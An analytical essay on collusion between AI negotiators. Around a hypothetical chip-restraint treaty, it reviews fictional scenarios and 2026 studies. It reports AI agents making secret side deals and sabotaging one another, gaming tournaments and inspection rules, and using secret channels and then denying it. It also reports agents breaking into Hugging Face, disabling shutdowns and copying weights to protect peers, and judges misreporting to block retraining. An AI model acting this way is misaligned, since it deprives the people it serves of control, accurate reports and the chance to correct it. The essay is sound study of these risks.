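Suppose Harrow's and Linden's AIs can reach three outcomes. In the third, they add their side agreement about the hidden chips to the restraint agreement.

| | Each laboratory gets | Each AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 1 | 0 |
| Open restraint agreement | 3 | 1 |
| Restraint with a side agreement | 2 | 3 |

Both AIs prefer the side agreement. If they make it, each laboratory's score rises from 1 to 2, and both boards will probably be glad they trusted their AIs. The boards can see that gain, but not the extra point each laboratory would have had if the AIs had bargained honestly.

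The AIs here have identical preferences, so their collective alignment is 1. If failing to cooperate means no deal, their collective capability is one third under the open agreement and 1 under the side agreement. As that capability rises from 0 to one third to 1, each laboratory's score rises from 1 to 3 and then falls to 2. The laboratories would do best with AIs that could make an open agreement but not a secret one.

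This pattern is unusual. Sourbut and colleagues generated random delegation games and found that principals did better on average as each of the four measures rose. But in Harrow's game, the AIs' interests diverge from the laboratories' just where cooperation becomes most profitable for the AIs.

Individual alignment reveals the problem only if the side agreement is included among the outcomes. With the scaling from Sourbut and colleagues' experiments, each AI's alignment over the three outcomes is about 0.42. Preferences unrelated to the laboratory's would score about 0.29. Without the side agreement, alignment is exactly 1, because the AI and its laboratory both prefer the open agreement to no deal. A test that offered the AIs only those two options would therefore miss the problem.

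Adding up everybody's scores doesn't reveal the problem either, because Harrow asked its AI to bargain for Harrow, not to maximise the total. The open agreement gives the two laboratories and two AIs a total of 8, and the side agreement gives them 10, so someone who thought the AIs' interests mattered as much as the laboratories' might even prefer the side agreement.

In practice, nobody could fill in the table. Sourbut and colleagues found alignment much easier to estimate than capability, but their method used samples that included the scores of both the AIs and the principals. Harrow's directors might be able to give their own scores for the outcomes, but they can't read their AI's scores off its weights, and an AI that wanted a side agreement would have a reason to misreport them.

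### What the scores leave out

Suppose the AIs had asked for the 6,000 chips openly, and both boards had agreed because a score of 2 is better than 1. Everybody's score would be the same as under the side agreement, but it would be odd to call this collusion, because the boards would have known what they were giving up. They might reasonably ask why their AIs wanted chips in return for a deal, and a properly corrigible AI would not withhold a deal to get them. Still, the boards could refuse, bargain or retrain the AIs, and the side agreement takes those choices away.

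An agreement can also be collusion when it benefits both laboratories. Suppose Harrow's directors order their AI to keep its foothold in Linden's network, and Linden's directors give the same order. The AIs secretly agree to remove both footholds and report that they are still there. Each laboratory's score rises from 1 to 3, and the AIs gain nothing for themselves, but the agreement is still collusion because it goes against the principals' wishes. This is true even if it prevents a disaster. Only the AIs have judged that it does, and the directors can't correct a mistake they don't know about.

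So there are two better tests of collusion than the scores: whether each principal authorised the term, and whether its AI would describe the term truthfully if asked. The second test covers only what the AI would say if asked, because AIs settle thousands of details that no director wants to hear about. An AI that doesn't mention the time of an inspection isn't hiding it, as long as the time is in the records and the AI would give it to anyone at Harrow who asked.

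A bad deal can pass both tests. Suppose Harrow's and Linden's AIs are choosing between two treaties. The first is worth 5 to Harrow and 1 to Linden, and the second is worth 3 to Harrow and 4 to Linden. Each AI ranks the treaties as its own laboratory does, but Harrow's AI triples Harrow's scores. If the AIs choose the treaty with the highest total of their scores, they choose the first, by 16 to 13, although the second has the higher total by the laboratories' own scores, 7 to 6.

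Sourbut and colleagues prove that this can happen even with perfect alignment and capability. Those conditions guarantee only that no other outcome would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Linden's directors would have good reason to have their AI renegotiate, but if it told them the terms and they signed, nobody colluded against them.

### The treaties in AI 2027

Writers have imagined collusion between AIs on a much larger scale. Their scenarios are useful for testing a definition of collusion because the reader can see what each AI is thinking, but they are not evidence that AIs will behave this way, since the writers chose what happens.

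In the race ending of AI 2027, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a fictional American laboratory called OpenBrain finds signs that its AI, Agent-4, has goals of its own. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 then secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to gather power and remove threats in order to protect Agent-4 rather than the people Agent-5 is supposed to serve.

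OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4 to monitor Agent-5, so the inspector and its target are on the same side, as in the contractor example. Agent-5 also builds a tool that is supposed to reveal what an AI is thinking. The tool is accurate in every test but falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

In the scenario, China's leader, whose advisers have made him afraid of misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions for a treaty to pause development. The American president refuses because the United States is winning. The AIs later reach their own agreement. According to an online post by Gatlen, a critic of the scenario, Agent-5 and the AI of the Chinese laboratory DeepCent build a joint successor whose values combine their own.

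If Harrow's and Linden's boards agreed to build a successor that combined the two laboratories' goals, that would be an extraordinary merger, but not collusion. The successor in AI 2027 instead combines the goals of the AIs themselves. OpenBrain could not meaningfully have authorised this, because nobody there knew what Agent-5 really wanted.

In the ending of AI 2027 where OpenBrain slows down, it shuts Agent-4 down. A 2026 scenario by a writer working with the same team explores what would happen if Agent-4 resisted. The writer borrowed the idea of an enforcer called Consensus-1 from AI 2027, and was surprised by how closely the result resembled that ending.

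### Three AIs divide up space

In the 2026 scenario, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and secretly allies with DeepCent's AI. After the United States shuts it down, it spreads its weights across the internet and offers its services to other governments. More than a dozen countries start using it, and it gains control of some of their weapons. The alliance then approaches Elara-3, another American laboratory's AI, which is loyal to its developers and the American government.

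The allied AIs could do enormous damage in a war but would probably lose it. They offer to leave Earth alone in return for most of the rest of the universe. Elara-3 accepts a split of 50/25/25. The AIs plan a public arms control treaty and will build Consensus-1 to enforce both the treaty and the split.

| AI | Whom it is supposed to serve | Share of space | What it tells them |
|---|---|---|---|
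| Deep-2 (DeepCent's AI) | China | 50%, for itself | The treaty, but not the split |
| Agent-4 | The countries that host it | 25%, for itself | The treaty, but not the split |
| Elara-3 | The United States and its allies | 25%, for them | Everything |

Deep-2 and Agent-4 are colluding, because their governments have authorised a treaty without knowing that its enforcer will also hand most of space to the AIs. By the two tests, Elara-3 did not collude against its own principal. It negotiated without supervision, but it reported the whole discussion to the White House, which decided to go ahead.

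The White House's AI did help two other AIs deceive their principals. A company that bribes a rival's negotiator isn't betraying its own shareholders, but it is a party to the negotiator's betrayal. An agreement is therefore not safe for both sides just because one side's AI is honest with its principal. The White House may be happy with this arrangement, but if governments expect rival AIs to recruit their own, they will be slow to let any AI negotiate.

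The treaty also causes great hardship before it brings benefits. Until factories can produce enough chips that run only Consensus-1, the countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, and the economy falls into disarray. Some people discuss leaving the treaty, but the AIs on every side advise their governments to stay in. Two of these AIs have a secret stake in that advice, which is harmful even if the advice is good, because the leaders who rely on them can't take that stake into account.

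China's government realises too late that Deep-2 betrayed it and eventually falls, and humanity permanently loses three quarters of space. The writer tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which Consensus-1 protected many countries' interests, but both ran into problems. The writer couldn't say whether the cause was something about the world or a lack of imagination.

### Could unequal AIs make such a deal?

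Gatlen doubts that Agent-5 and DeepCent's AI could build a joint successor even if both wanted to. A few months' difference in progress could leave one AI far more capable than the other, and the weaker one couldn't tell whether the stronger was cheating while they built the successor. Gatlen's intuitive estimate is a 90% chance that Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract its own values and transplant them accurately. During that time, human overseers could become suspicious, or somebody could build a more capable AI.

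The weaker AI, DeepCent's, would still have something to bargain with. It might persuade China to bomb American data centres, for example. Gatlen therefore suggests a simpler contract, a lottery to decide which AI is deleted. Suppose open competition would destroy both AIs half the time, leave Agent-5 in control 40% of the time and leave DeepCent's AI in control 10% of the time. A lottery that deleted Agent-5 with a probability of 20% and DeepCent's AI with a probability of 80% would double each AI's chance of ending up in control. But the AIs would need somebody to run the lottery and make sure the loser was deleted, and Gatlen thinks problems like this may make any cooperation too difficult.

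The contract could be worse for the people the AIs are supposed to serve. Without it, there is a 50% chance that neither AI takes control, which might be the best outcome for those people if they survived the fight. The contract removes that chance. Conflict between AIs, though bad for their principals when the AIs are loyal, can protect them when the AIs are disloyal. Many proposed ways of making AI safe rely on this by having one AI check or argue against another, and Hammond and colleagues warn that these methods may fail if the AIs learn to collude.

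Gatlen's objection is a good reason to doubt the grander treaties. In the 2026 scenario, even the AIs that design Consensus-1 aren't completely sure that it will honour their split. The objection is much weaker against the agreement to stay silent about 6,000 hidden chips. That agreement doesn't require the AIs to combine their values, an AI that cheats exposes itself, and the stronger AI has as much to lose from a report as the weaker one. Small side agreements are therefore more plausible than a secret deal to divide the universe. The evidence on whether existing AIs make them comes from experiments and markets.

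### When no human can follow the deal

Suppose Harrow's board authorises its AI to accept any terms that keep Harrow safe, and the AI returns with a treaty of 40,000 clauses. The AI hides none of them. One clause, deep in a schedule about cooling equipment, lets each AI use the other laboratory's spare capacity for "maintenance". The board approves the treaty because nobody had time to read it all.

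Disclosure is meant to give the board a chance to object. A clause that no director could find or understand gives them no such chance, even if the AI can say that it had a mandate and disclosed everything. If the AI knew the board would have rejected the clause, including it in that form was a way of hiding it.

An AI that can't make the treaty any simpler is harder to judge. AI 2027 illustrates the difference with Agent-4, which claims its research is too complicated for people and gives needlessly confusing explanations when they ask about it. Some of the work really is too complicated, but not all of it. An AI that makes a deal harder to understand than it has to be is concealing something. But an AI is not colluding if it explains a complicated deal as well as anybody could and warns the board about the parts it can't explain, even if the board signs without understanding them.

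The board would then be taking a risk, which it could reduce by giving the AI a narrower mandate. For example, it could refuse to let the AI agree to anything that gives either AI resources of its own, however the treaty describes them. The AI could still negotiate 40,000 clauses about cooling equipment, but it would clearly have no authority to agree to the one about maintenance.

### When the deal serves leaders and not their people

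Suppose two presidents tell their AIs to negotiate an arms control treaty with a secret clause requiring each AI to warn the other country's president of any protest or plot that might remove him from office. Both AIs follow their instructions exactly and tell the presidents everything.

Whether this is collusion depends on who each AI's principal is, which the definition can't settle but a country's law might. If the principal is the president, this isn't collusion between AIs. If the principal is the state, acting through its constitution, then neither president had the authority to approve the clause, and each AI is helping to hide it from the people who could object. An AI that followed the constitution would refuse the clause whoever ordered it.

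Tirole's picture of an organisation fits this case because a president is also an agent. He serves the voters, who rely on officials, courts and the press to find out what he is doing. When an AI replaces those officials, it can collude with the president without betraying anyone who gives it orders. The two can agree to misreport to the voters, just as the contractor and the inspector agreed to misreport to the owner.

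The 2026 scenario has a milder version of this problem. Elara-3 tells the White House about the division of space, but only the highest levels of the American government know. America's closest allies have votes on some major decisions about AI, and a quarter of space is supposed to be for them as well. The American public doesn't know that its government has given the rest away. Elara-3 may have been perfectly loyal to the people it reported to while leaving almost everyone it was supposed to serve uninformed.

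### When somebody else pays

An agreement that both principals fully support can still harm other people. This is collusion in the ordinary sense, as when firms collude against their customers, but the AIs aren't colluding against their principals. The two problems need different remedies, because Harrow's directors have good reason to look for a side agreement that costs Harrow money but very little reason to look for an open one that costs other people money.

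A restraint agreement can look a lot like a cartel. Suppose Harrow and Linden rent out computing capacity. Without an agreement, each laboratory would have 80,000 chips and rent them out for $2 an hour each, so together they would earn $320,000 an hour. If their AIs agree on a ceiling of 60,000 chips each and the price rises to $3, the laboratories earn $360,000 an hour. They would want this ceiling even if neither had ever feared the other.

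One way to tell a security agreement from a cartel is whether the parties would still sign if they couldn't profit from the higher price. They could give up that profit by, for example, paying the extra revenue into a public fund. They could also limit only what makes them dangerous to each other, such as large training runs, and leave the rental business alone. But a limit on all chips is the easiest to verify, and it also costs customers the most.

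## What have AI agents done when they met?

In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an experiment that put AIs in roughly the same position as Harrow's and Linden's. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* describes three copies of one model, each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine that all three could change, and no copy knew at first that the others existed. The researchers gave the copies four hours in each run and ran the experiment 120 times with each model they tested.

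Only one of the three orders could be carried out. Copies of every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began sabotaging them while protecting their own work. They disabled one another's accounts, repeatedly shut down one another's software, and planted malicious code disguised as another copy's. None had been ordered to harm anybody, and each was trying to finish a job for its user.

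### Truces, lockouts and tournaments

A run counted as settled by force if one copy locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. With Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

Successful truces often began when a copy worked out that the others had conflicting orders and weren't hostile. The copies left one another apologies, removed their malicious code and asked a person to intervene. The users would probably have wanted that last step, because only they could decide which order to drop.

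The 98% figure covers only how the runs ended. In some runs with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one copy won by locking the others out, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models aren't necessarily better at coordinating, and can use force sooner. A truce that follows a lockout depends on the winner's goodwill, since the other copies have little left to bargain with. If Harrow's AI locked Linden out of Linden's own network, even for an hour, Linden might not wait to see whether the AI relented.

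In several runs, copies of Mythos 5 settled the matter themselves with a tournament. They agreed to compare how well the program ran in each language, and the losers would give way. The Rust copy looked for tests that would seem neutral to the others but would probably favour Rust. In its private reasoning, it reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". It won, and the Go and TypeScript copies conceded and abandoned their users' instructions.

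The losing agents showed the restraint that these agreements need. They could have kept sabotaging the winner, but they followed a rule they had accepted before they knew who would win, although nobody enforced it. They also disobeyed their users, who had asked for Go and TypeScript, and nobody had authorised them to let a contest decide whether to carry out those requests. An AI that promises without authorisation to accept a tournament's result is promising both to restrain itself and to disobey its users if it loses.

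Two of the three users were bound to be disappointed, but the copies also took away the users' chance to decide how the winner would be chosen. A user might gladly have accepted a tournament but objected to tests that a rival copy had picked to suit itself. If Harrow's AI staked part of Harrow's computing capacity on a contest with Linden's AI, Harrow's board would want to know beforehand. Anthropic describes the problem as a trade-off in which the benefits of autonomy come at the expense of corrigibility and oversight.

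### Fixing prices

Anthropic's researchers also had three to eight agents sell the same product in a Bertrand game. In this standard model, sellers set prices and buyers go to the cheapest, so competition should push prices down towards cost. Every agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit.

When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One said in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list of offers.

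Anthropic counts the silent matching as collusion too, though an honest competitor might also match a rival's price. Collusion and honest matching are hard to tell apart without knowing how far the price stayed above cost. Banning messages between Harrow's and Linden's AIs would not stop them from coordinating through anything both could see.

*Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, an online post, describes a simulated auction in which models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to form cartels and set minimum prices. Their only stated goal was to maximise profit over the session. Another model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored each game out of ten for illegality. According to the post, the share of games that scored 7 or more ranged from 75% for Grok 4 to 19% for an earlier Grok model.

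Those figures are rough. The analyst, o3, was also one of the players, and it scored 51% of its own games at 7 or more. The prompt also described each agent as a pure execution algorithm, which may have discouraged the agents from considering whether their trades were legal. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Contracts that the agents wrote

Cartels and truces last only while each party expects the others to keep to them. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models cooperate better when they can write binding terms.

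Two players cross a board of 16 squares from one corner to the opposite one. Entering a red or blue square uses up a chip of the same color. Each player has two green chips, and the rest of one player's chips are all red while the other's are all blue. A player that reaches the goal scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that doesn't scores nothing. The highest possible combined score is 140. On 20 of the 80 boards, each player could finish alone. On another 20, neither could finish without help, and on the remaining 40, only one player could finish alone.

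Without a contract, a player could promise to pay the other for moving onto a particular colour later in the game, but nothing enforced the promise. On average, players failed to pay 32% of the time when payment was due, ranging from 1% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B, a small model. Some of these failures may not have been deliberate, because a player could also run out of chips.

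The researchers then let the players negotiate a contract before the first move. The table gives results for the boards where neither player could finish alone.

| Agreement | How it took effect | Both players finished |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | Players relied on promises made during the game | 61% |
| Squares to pay for, written as code | The game moved the chips automatically | 79% |
| Squares to pay for, in plain language | A judge model reread the negotiation and decided whether it covered each move | 46% |

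Across all the boards, the contract written as code raised the average joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum, or from about 108 points to 125. The players could still make ordinary promises, but they made 38% fewer of them.

The plain-language contract did worse than no contract, although it covered as much as the coded one. Both covered about 2.6 squares a game, when the players needed help with four. Players with a plain-language contract proposed and accepted about half as many further trades as players with a coded one. They cited the contract as a reason for 94% of the trades they turned down, compared with 74% for players with a coded contract. Wyse and colleagues conclude that the models relied too heavily on what they had already agreed. A partial restraint agreement could have a similar effect. If Harrow's and Linden's AIs had a treaty that covered only chips, they might become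 less willing to settle a dispute about network access.

A third kind of contract let players promise each other some of the points they would earn for finishing. These deals were often lopsided. On 39% of the boards where only one player could finish alone, only one player promised the other any points. Stronger players who made a take-it-or-leave-it offer on such boards had an average net gain of 7.4 points.

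With the coded contract about squares, however, the weaker player benefited. Its average score on the unequal boards rose by 68%, while the stronger player's didn't change significantly. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the models may have missed shorter routes a contract could open up for the stronger player, and defaulted to balanced terms. If Harrow were well ahead and its AI negotiated as these models did, Linden would gain and Harrow would have little reason to sign.

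The game also carried out the contracts' coded terms, an advantage that Harrow and Linden would lack. Neither player could change its mind, and a player that owed a chip after running out scored zero. The experiment therefore measured how well models use an enforcer that never fails. The 32% of broken promises is a better guide to what the same models do without one, but it comes from one-off games in which neither player had a reputation to protect. Each of the six models played only against a copy of itself, usually once per board, and all six are well behind the best models of late 2026.

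### Spotting a liar

Even a perfectly enforced contract won't help an AI that believes false reports about the other side. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't warned that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict the honest scouts' reports. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models fell to 62%.

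Trusting too little can be just as harmful. In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew pointed to the wrong choice, but each agent also knew something the others didn't, and together these facts pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models did so only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

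The scouts experiment is an easier test than an arms inspection would be. In an inspection, Linden's AI might be the only source of information about a hidden data centre. No other report could then contradict it, so an agent that is good at noticing contradictions would do no better than a gullible one.

### Approving work without the evidence

Inspectors may also be unable to get the evidence their rules require. Xinrui Shi, Yanzhe Zhang and Diyi Yang gave pairs of agents this problem in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction* (2026). An article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, describes the experiment and its results.

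Each pair did ten rounds of tasks, such as testing code or searching a database. After each round, the agents discussed their work over a chat channel and voted to accept or reject each other's results. A rule allowed them to accept only after receiving the other agent's complete log. But the logs averaged 5,289 characters and the channel carried at most 1,000 per turn, so in practice the rule required them to reject everything.

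*PROVE* (2026), a follow-up study that uses the same prompts, describes the rewards. An agent earned 10 points if its partner's verdict on its work was correct and another 10 if its own verdict on the partner's work was correct. The prompt told it to maximise its total reward while complying with the rule about logs. The agents completed 85–94% of the tasks correctly. At 90% accuracy, a pair that always accepted would average 18 points each per round, compared with 2 for a pair that always obeyed the rule.

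Ten models took part, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek. Agents colluded at some point in 94% of the sequences and in 66% of all rounds, and in 79% of cases the collusion became a settled habit. They got there in different ways:

- Gemini 3.7 Flash usually negotiated openly, with the agents agreeing in the chat that both would accept.
- GPT-5.6 Luna most often followed its partner's lead. Once one agent had broken the rule and earned points, the other did the same.
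- Claude Opus 4.6 mostly needed no agreement. Both agents separately decided to ignore the rule.

When the researchers rewarded agents for accepting work whether or not it was correct, Gemini's rate of collusion fell from 72% to zero. Rzeczpospolita interprets this as a sign that the agents broke the rule only when they could justify it by the larger purpose of judging the work accurately. This is reassuring about the agents' motives but not about their inspections, because an agent that accepts everything is right nine times in ten while missing every failure, and arms inspections exist to catch rare failures.

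Collusion also disappeared when the researchers erased the agents' memory between rounds. The agents needed a shared history to learn that they could rely on each other. Harrow's and Linden's AIs would also need a shared history if they used tit for tat to keep their agreement, so erasing their memories to prevent collusion could also destroy the trust an honest agreement depends on.

The 94% comes from a situation that the researchers designed to make obedience almost worthless. An inspector who can get the evidence has much less reason to guess. But tight deadlines and limited access are normal in inspections, and this experiment suggests that an AI working under those conditions may report what it believes instead of what it has checked.

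### Secret tools and secret channels

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, offered twelve models secret tools that would give them an advantage over other players in two games. Ten of the twelve accepted each tool at least 98% of the time. One tool was a private channel to a partner, and the other was a set of private hints about strategy. The offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the others, and the agent could refuse without penalty.

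The two that refused, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, were responding largely to the wording. When the researchers described the same private channel neutrally, without calling it unfair, Claude accepted it every time and Qwen 58% of the time. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, followed the same pattern. Some of the newer models also denied accepting it when only their public report was visible. An AI that accepts a secret channel and then denies it fails both tests of an honest agreement, because its principal never authorised the channel and can't learn about it by asking.

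Wording could also make models more cautious. Acceptance among the larger models fell to between 0 and 16% when the offer mentioned ethical concerns, but someone trying to recruit Harrow's AI would have no reason to do so.

Four small open models then played the games with the tools. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down, claim that they match a target card, and may challenge the previous player's claim. Like the AI inspectors who ignored each other's hidden chips, agents with a private channel gained by agreeing not to check each other. They promised not to challenge their partners in about 74% of their messages. Their challenge rate fell from 97.6% to 30.7%, and their score rose from about 10 points a game to 32.

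The high acceptance rate seems better explained by a willingness to accept what the game offers than by disloyalty. The offer came from the game's designer, the closest thing the agents had to a principal, and it harmed other players. When the researchers stopped attributing the offer to the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the private channel fell from 100% to 52%, though most other models that had accepted it still did. The instruction to win also affected some agents. Without it, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints only 14% of the time.

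In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that were supposed to work together to schedule meetings, assign software tasks or move patients between hospitals. The researchers gave two members of each team a secret channel without asking them to misuse it. They then measured how far each agent fell short of the best result it could have got, given what the others did. The pair's advantage was the outsiders' average shortfall minus the pair's, so shortfalls of 0.3 and 0.1 would give an advantage of 0.2. Another model also read the conversations and scored them for signs of collusion.

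The secret channel increased the pair's advantage in 11 of 19 models, but the conversations looked clearly more collusive in only 2. Nakamura and colleagues take this as evidence of hidden collusion that someone reading only the messages would miss. The count by itself is weak evidence, because if the channel had no effect and the changes were random, 11 or more of the 19 models would show an increase about one time in three. Two agents may also coordinate better just because they can talk more, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra communication. In their example of an unprompted secret message, an agent tells its partner which task it has chosen so that they don't duplicate work.

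The evidence is clearer from tests in which the researchers told the pair to maximise its own joint reward. The pair's advantage rose in 15 of 19 models, which would happen by chance only about one time in a hundred. But some agents planned in their messages to favour themselves and then chose ordinary actions. In the hospital task, a pair of departments often had too little control to achieve its aims, while a pair that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually succeeded. Harrow therefore has more reason to worry about the AI that places its chip orders than about the one that writes its reports.

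### Message boards that nobody authorised

Agents have also coordinated in settings that were not designed to study collusion. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

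According to Anderson's post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, the agents began to call themselves a swarm, shared methods of attack, and cited their peers' participation as a reason to continue. At one point OpenAI cleared the board without realizing what it was, and the agents set it up again. When Anderson wrote the post, there was no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

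The agents' aims stayed modest. Anderson says they wanted the answers to their test, while METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring worked. Anderson also notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for a way to cheat, so the 700 are not a representative sample of OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for the test and used models less likely to refuse dangerous cyber tasks.

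The day before OpenAI's researchers presented their findings in August, Britain's AI Security Institute announced a similar case involving Mythos 5. During a security test, the model pressured the volunteer maintainer of an open-source program as part of an attempted attack on real systems. Copies in separate runs of the test also coordinated with one another. Anderson considers this case less egregious than the Hugging Face attack.

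A third case came to light in September. According to noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, an article on a company blog, investigators found about 18,000 messages that OpenAI agents had left on public wikis. The agents' task was to answer questions within a time limit, with no instruction to work together, but they settled on a meeting place and shared answers there. They also wrote tools that tracked when their sessions would end, and left notes to guide later agents.

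None of these cases involved AIs bargaining for rival principals. The agents on each board came from one developer and had similar tasks, so they had little to disagree about. OpenAI believes that its training contributed, because agents that learn to take orders from a coordinating agent may become too ready to defer to other agents in general. That readiness would be dangerous in a negotiator. Harrow's AI will also probably run as thousands of copies, and if they discuss a proposed treaty with one another, Harrow's directors may face a settled group opinion before they hear any of the arguments.

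### Would one model protect another?

Under a restraint agreement, an honest report by Harrow's AI might lead Linden to retrain or shut down its own AI. Researchers have studied whether a model in that position would withhold such a report.

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. All of them sometimes acted to protect another model, for example by introducing errors into their work, disabling a shutdown process or copying the other model's weights elsewhere. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026) that the prompts never mentioned protecting the other model. The models learned about their relationship with it from documents they found while working. In some cases, a model assigned to grade others appeared to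 do so accurately when it thought people were watching but changed the scores when it thought they weren't.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs*, an online replication that covered five of the eight models, confirmed that the effect exists and is stronger when the two AIs have worked well together. But the models protected a human employee who might be fired about as much as they protected an AI that might be shut down, so they may have been reluctant to harm any colleague rather than especially loyal to AIs. This distinction hardly matters for Linden's purposes, since a sympathetic inspector is unreliable whatever the source of its sympathy. It matters more for predicting collusion, because an AI that protects humans equally has no reason to side with other AIs against them.

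Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, compared AI judges from different developers. They collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an order on ethical grounds, either to help with experiments meant to distress AI models or to support the surveillance of citizens. Each judge had to say whether the model had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. They warned each judge that the model's developer would use a "no" to train future models not to refuse such orders.

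| Judge | Wrong answers when "no" would discourage refusals |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% |

When the researchers reversed the warning, so that a "yes" would discourage the behaviour, Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3.3% and Mythos Preview's to 16.7%. The transcripts were the same, so the judges were changing their answers because of what those answers would lead to. A stricter definition of following instructions reduced the problem, though some judges then often declined to answer. With the original definition and an explicit option to decline, several Claude models still gave wrong answers, up to 27% of the time for Sonnet 4.6.

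The researchers had deliberately chosen refusals that Claude models tend to care about, and they did not search as hard for values that would tempt GPT or Gemini to lie. The comparison therefore can't show that Claude models protect each other because they are Claude, or that a rival's model would make a more honest inspector. The Claude judges may have defended the refusals because they agreed with them, and would perhaps have done the same for any model that refused. Two rival AIs that shared a conviction, such as that nobody should build a certain weapon, could protect each other from correction even if they came from different developers.

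### How far do copies stand in for rivals?

Almost all this evidence comes from copies of the same model interacting with each other. Anthropic's three programming agents were copies of one model, as were both players in every game that Wyse and colleagues ran. Most of the teams in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments also consisted of copies of one model.

Copies of the same AI model behave very similarly. When Anthropic had 30 agents build a computer game together, 18 independently gave their first code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma where the agents could talk, they all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same moment, which ruined their scores.

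Experiments with copies of one AI could make truces look easier to reach than they would be between AIs that serve rivals. Suppose each of three agents is willing to accept a truce 80% of the time. If they decide independently, all three will accept only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If they are copies that always decide alike, all three will accept 80% of the time and all three will refuse the other 20%. Three independent agents would all refuse less than 1% of the time. Experiments with copies may therefore exaggerate both how often AIs agree and how often an agreement collapses all at once.

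The clearest results on models from different developers come from the part of the secret-tools experiment in which agents chose partners. When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the secret hints, they picked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner at least 95% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers and 5% of DeepSeek's led to an alliance. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always picked GPT-4.1, and 97% of its offers succeeded. Models from different developers can therefore form a secret alliance, and one model can prevent it by refusing. Claude's refusal may not be dependable, though, since it accepted the private channel once the offer no longer called it unfair. Zeng and Rudzicz didn't have these larger models play the games, so it is unclear whether the alliances would have lasted.

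Rivals will sometimes use copies of the same model. Two shops might both rent their pricing agent from one developer, and *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how two sellers can end up colluding when a shared model sets their prices. Experiments with copies closely match such cases. They are a much weaker match for competing laboratories or hostile states, which would train their own systems and probably train them to distrust the other side's. Such AIs might find it harder to agree and, for the same reason, harder to collude.

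Prompts are also a weak substitute for loyalty. The agents in these experiments learned whom to serve, or what score to maximise, from a few paragraphs of text, and they lost nothing real when a deal failed. A more informative test would have AIs from two developers negotiate limits on something each side's staff wanted, check each other's compliance, and then answer questions from their own side. Researchers could compare the answers with the logs.

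## How could both principals keep control of an agreement?

Most of the agents in those experiments had only a few paragraphs of instructions, and nobody checked on them until the end. Harrow's and Linden's boards could supervise their AIs much more closely. Suppose both boards want a two-year agreement that limits each laboratory's chips and removes the footholds from both networks. They can put a safeguard at every stage, but each safeguard misses something.

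### Writing the mandate

Harrow's board writes its AI's mandate before the AI contacts Linden's AI. The mandate might let the AI accept any common ceiling of 50,000 chips or more, and disclose how many chips Harrow owns but not where they are. It might forbid terms that give an AI resources of its own. It might forbid the AI to lock in any demand before the board has voted, because a race to commit first could end in a fight the board never chose.

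Companies already do a simple version of this. The Business Times' *AI agents in bond market arrive with a stealthy Microsoft trade* describes how the bank BNY and Microsoft had their AI agents negotiate a trade in US government debt. Microsoft told its agent what counted as a satisfactory trade, BNY restricted what the agents could do and whom they could deal with, and people approved the result.

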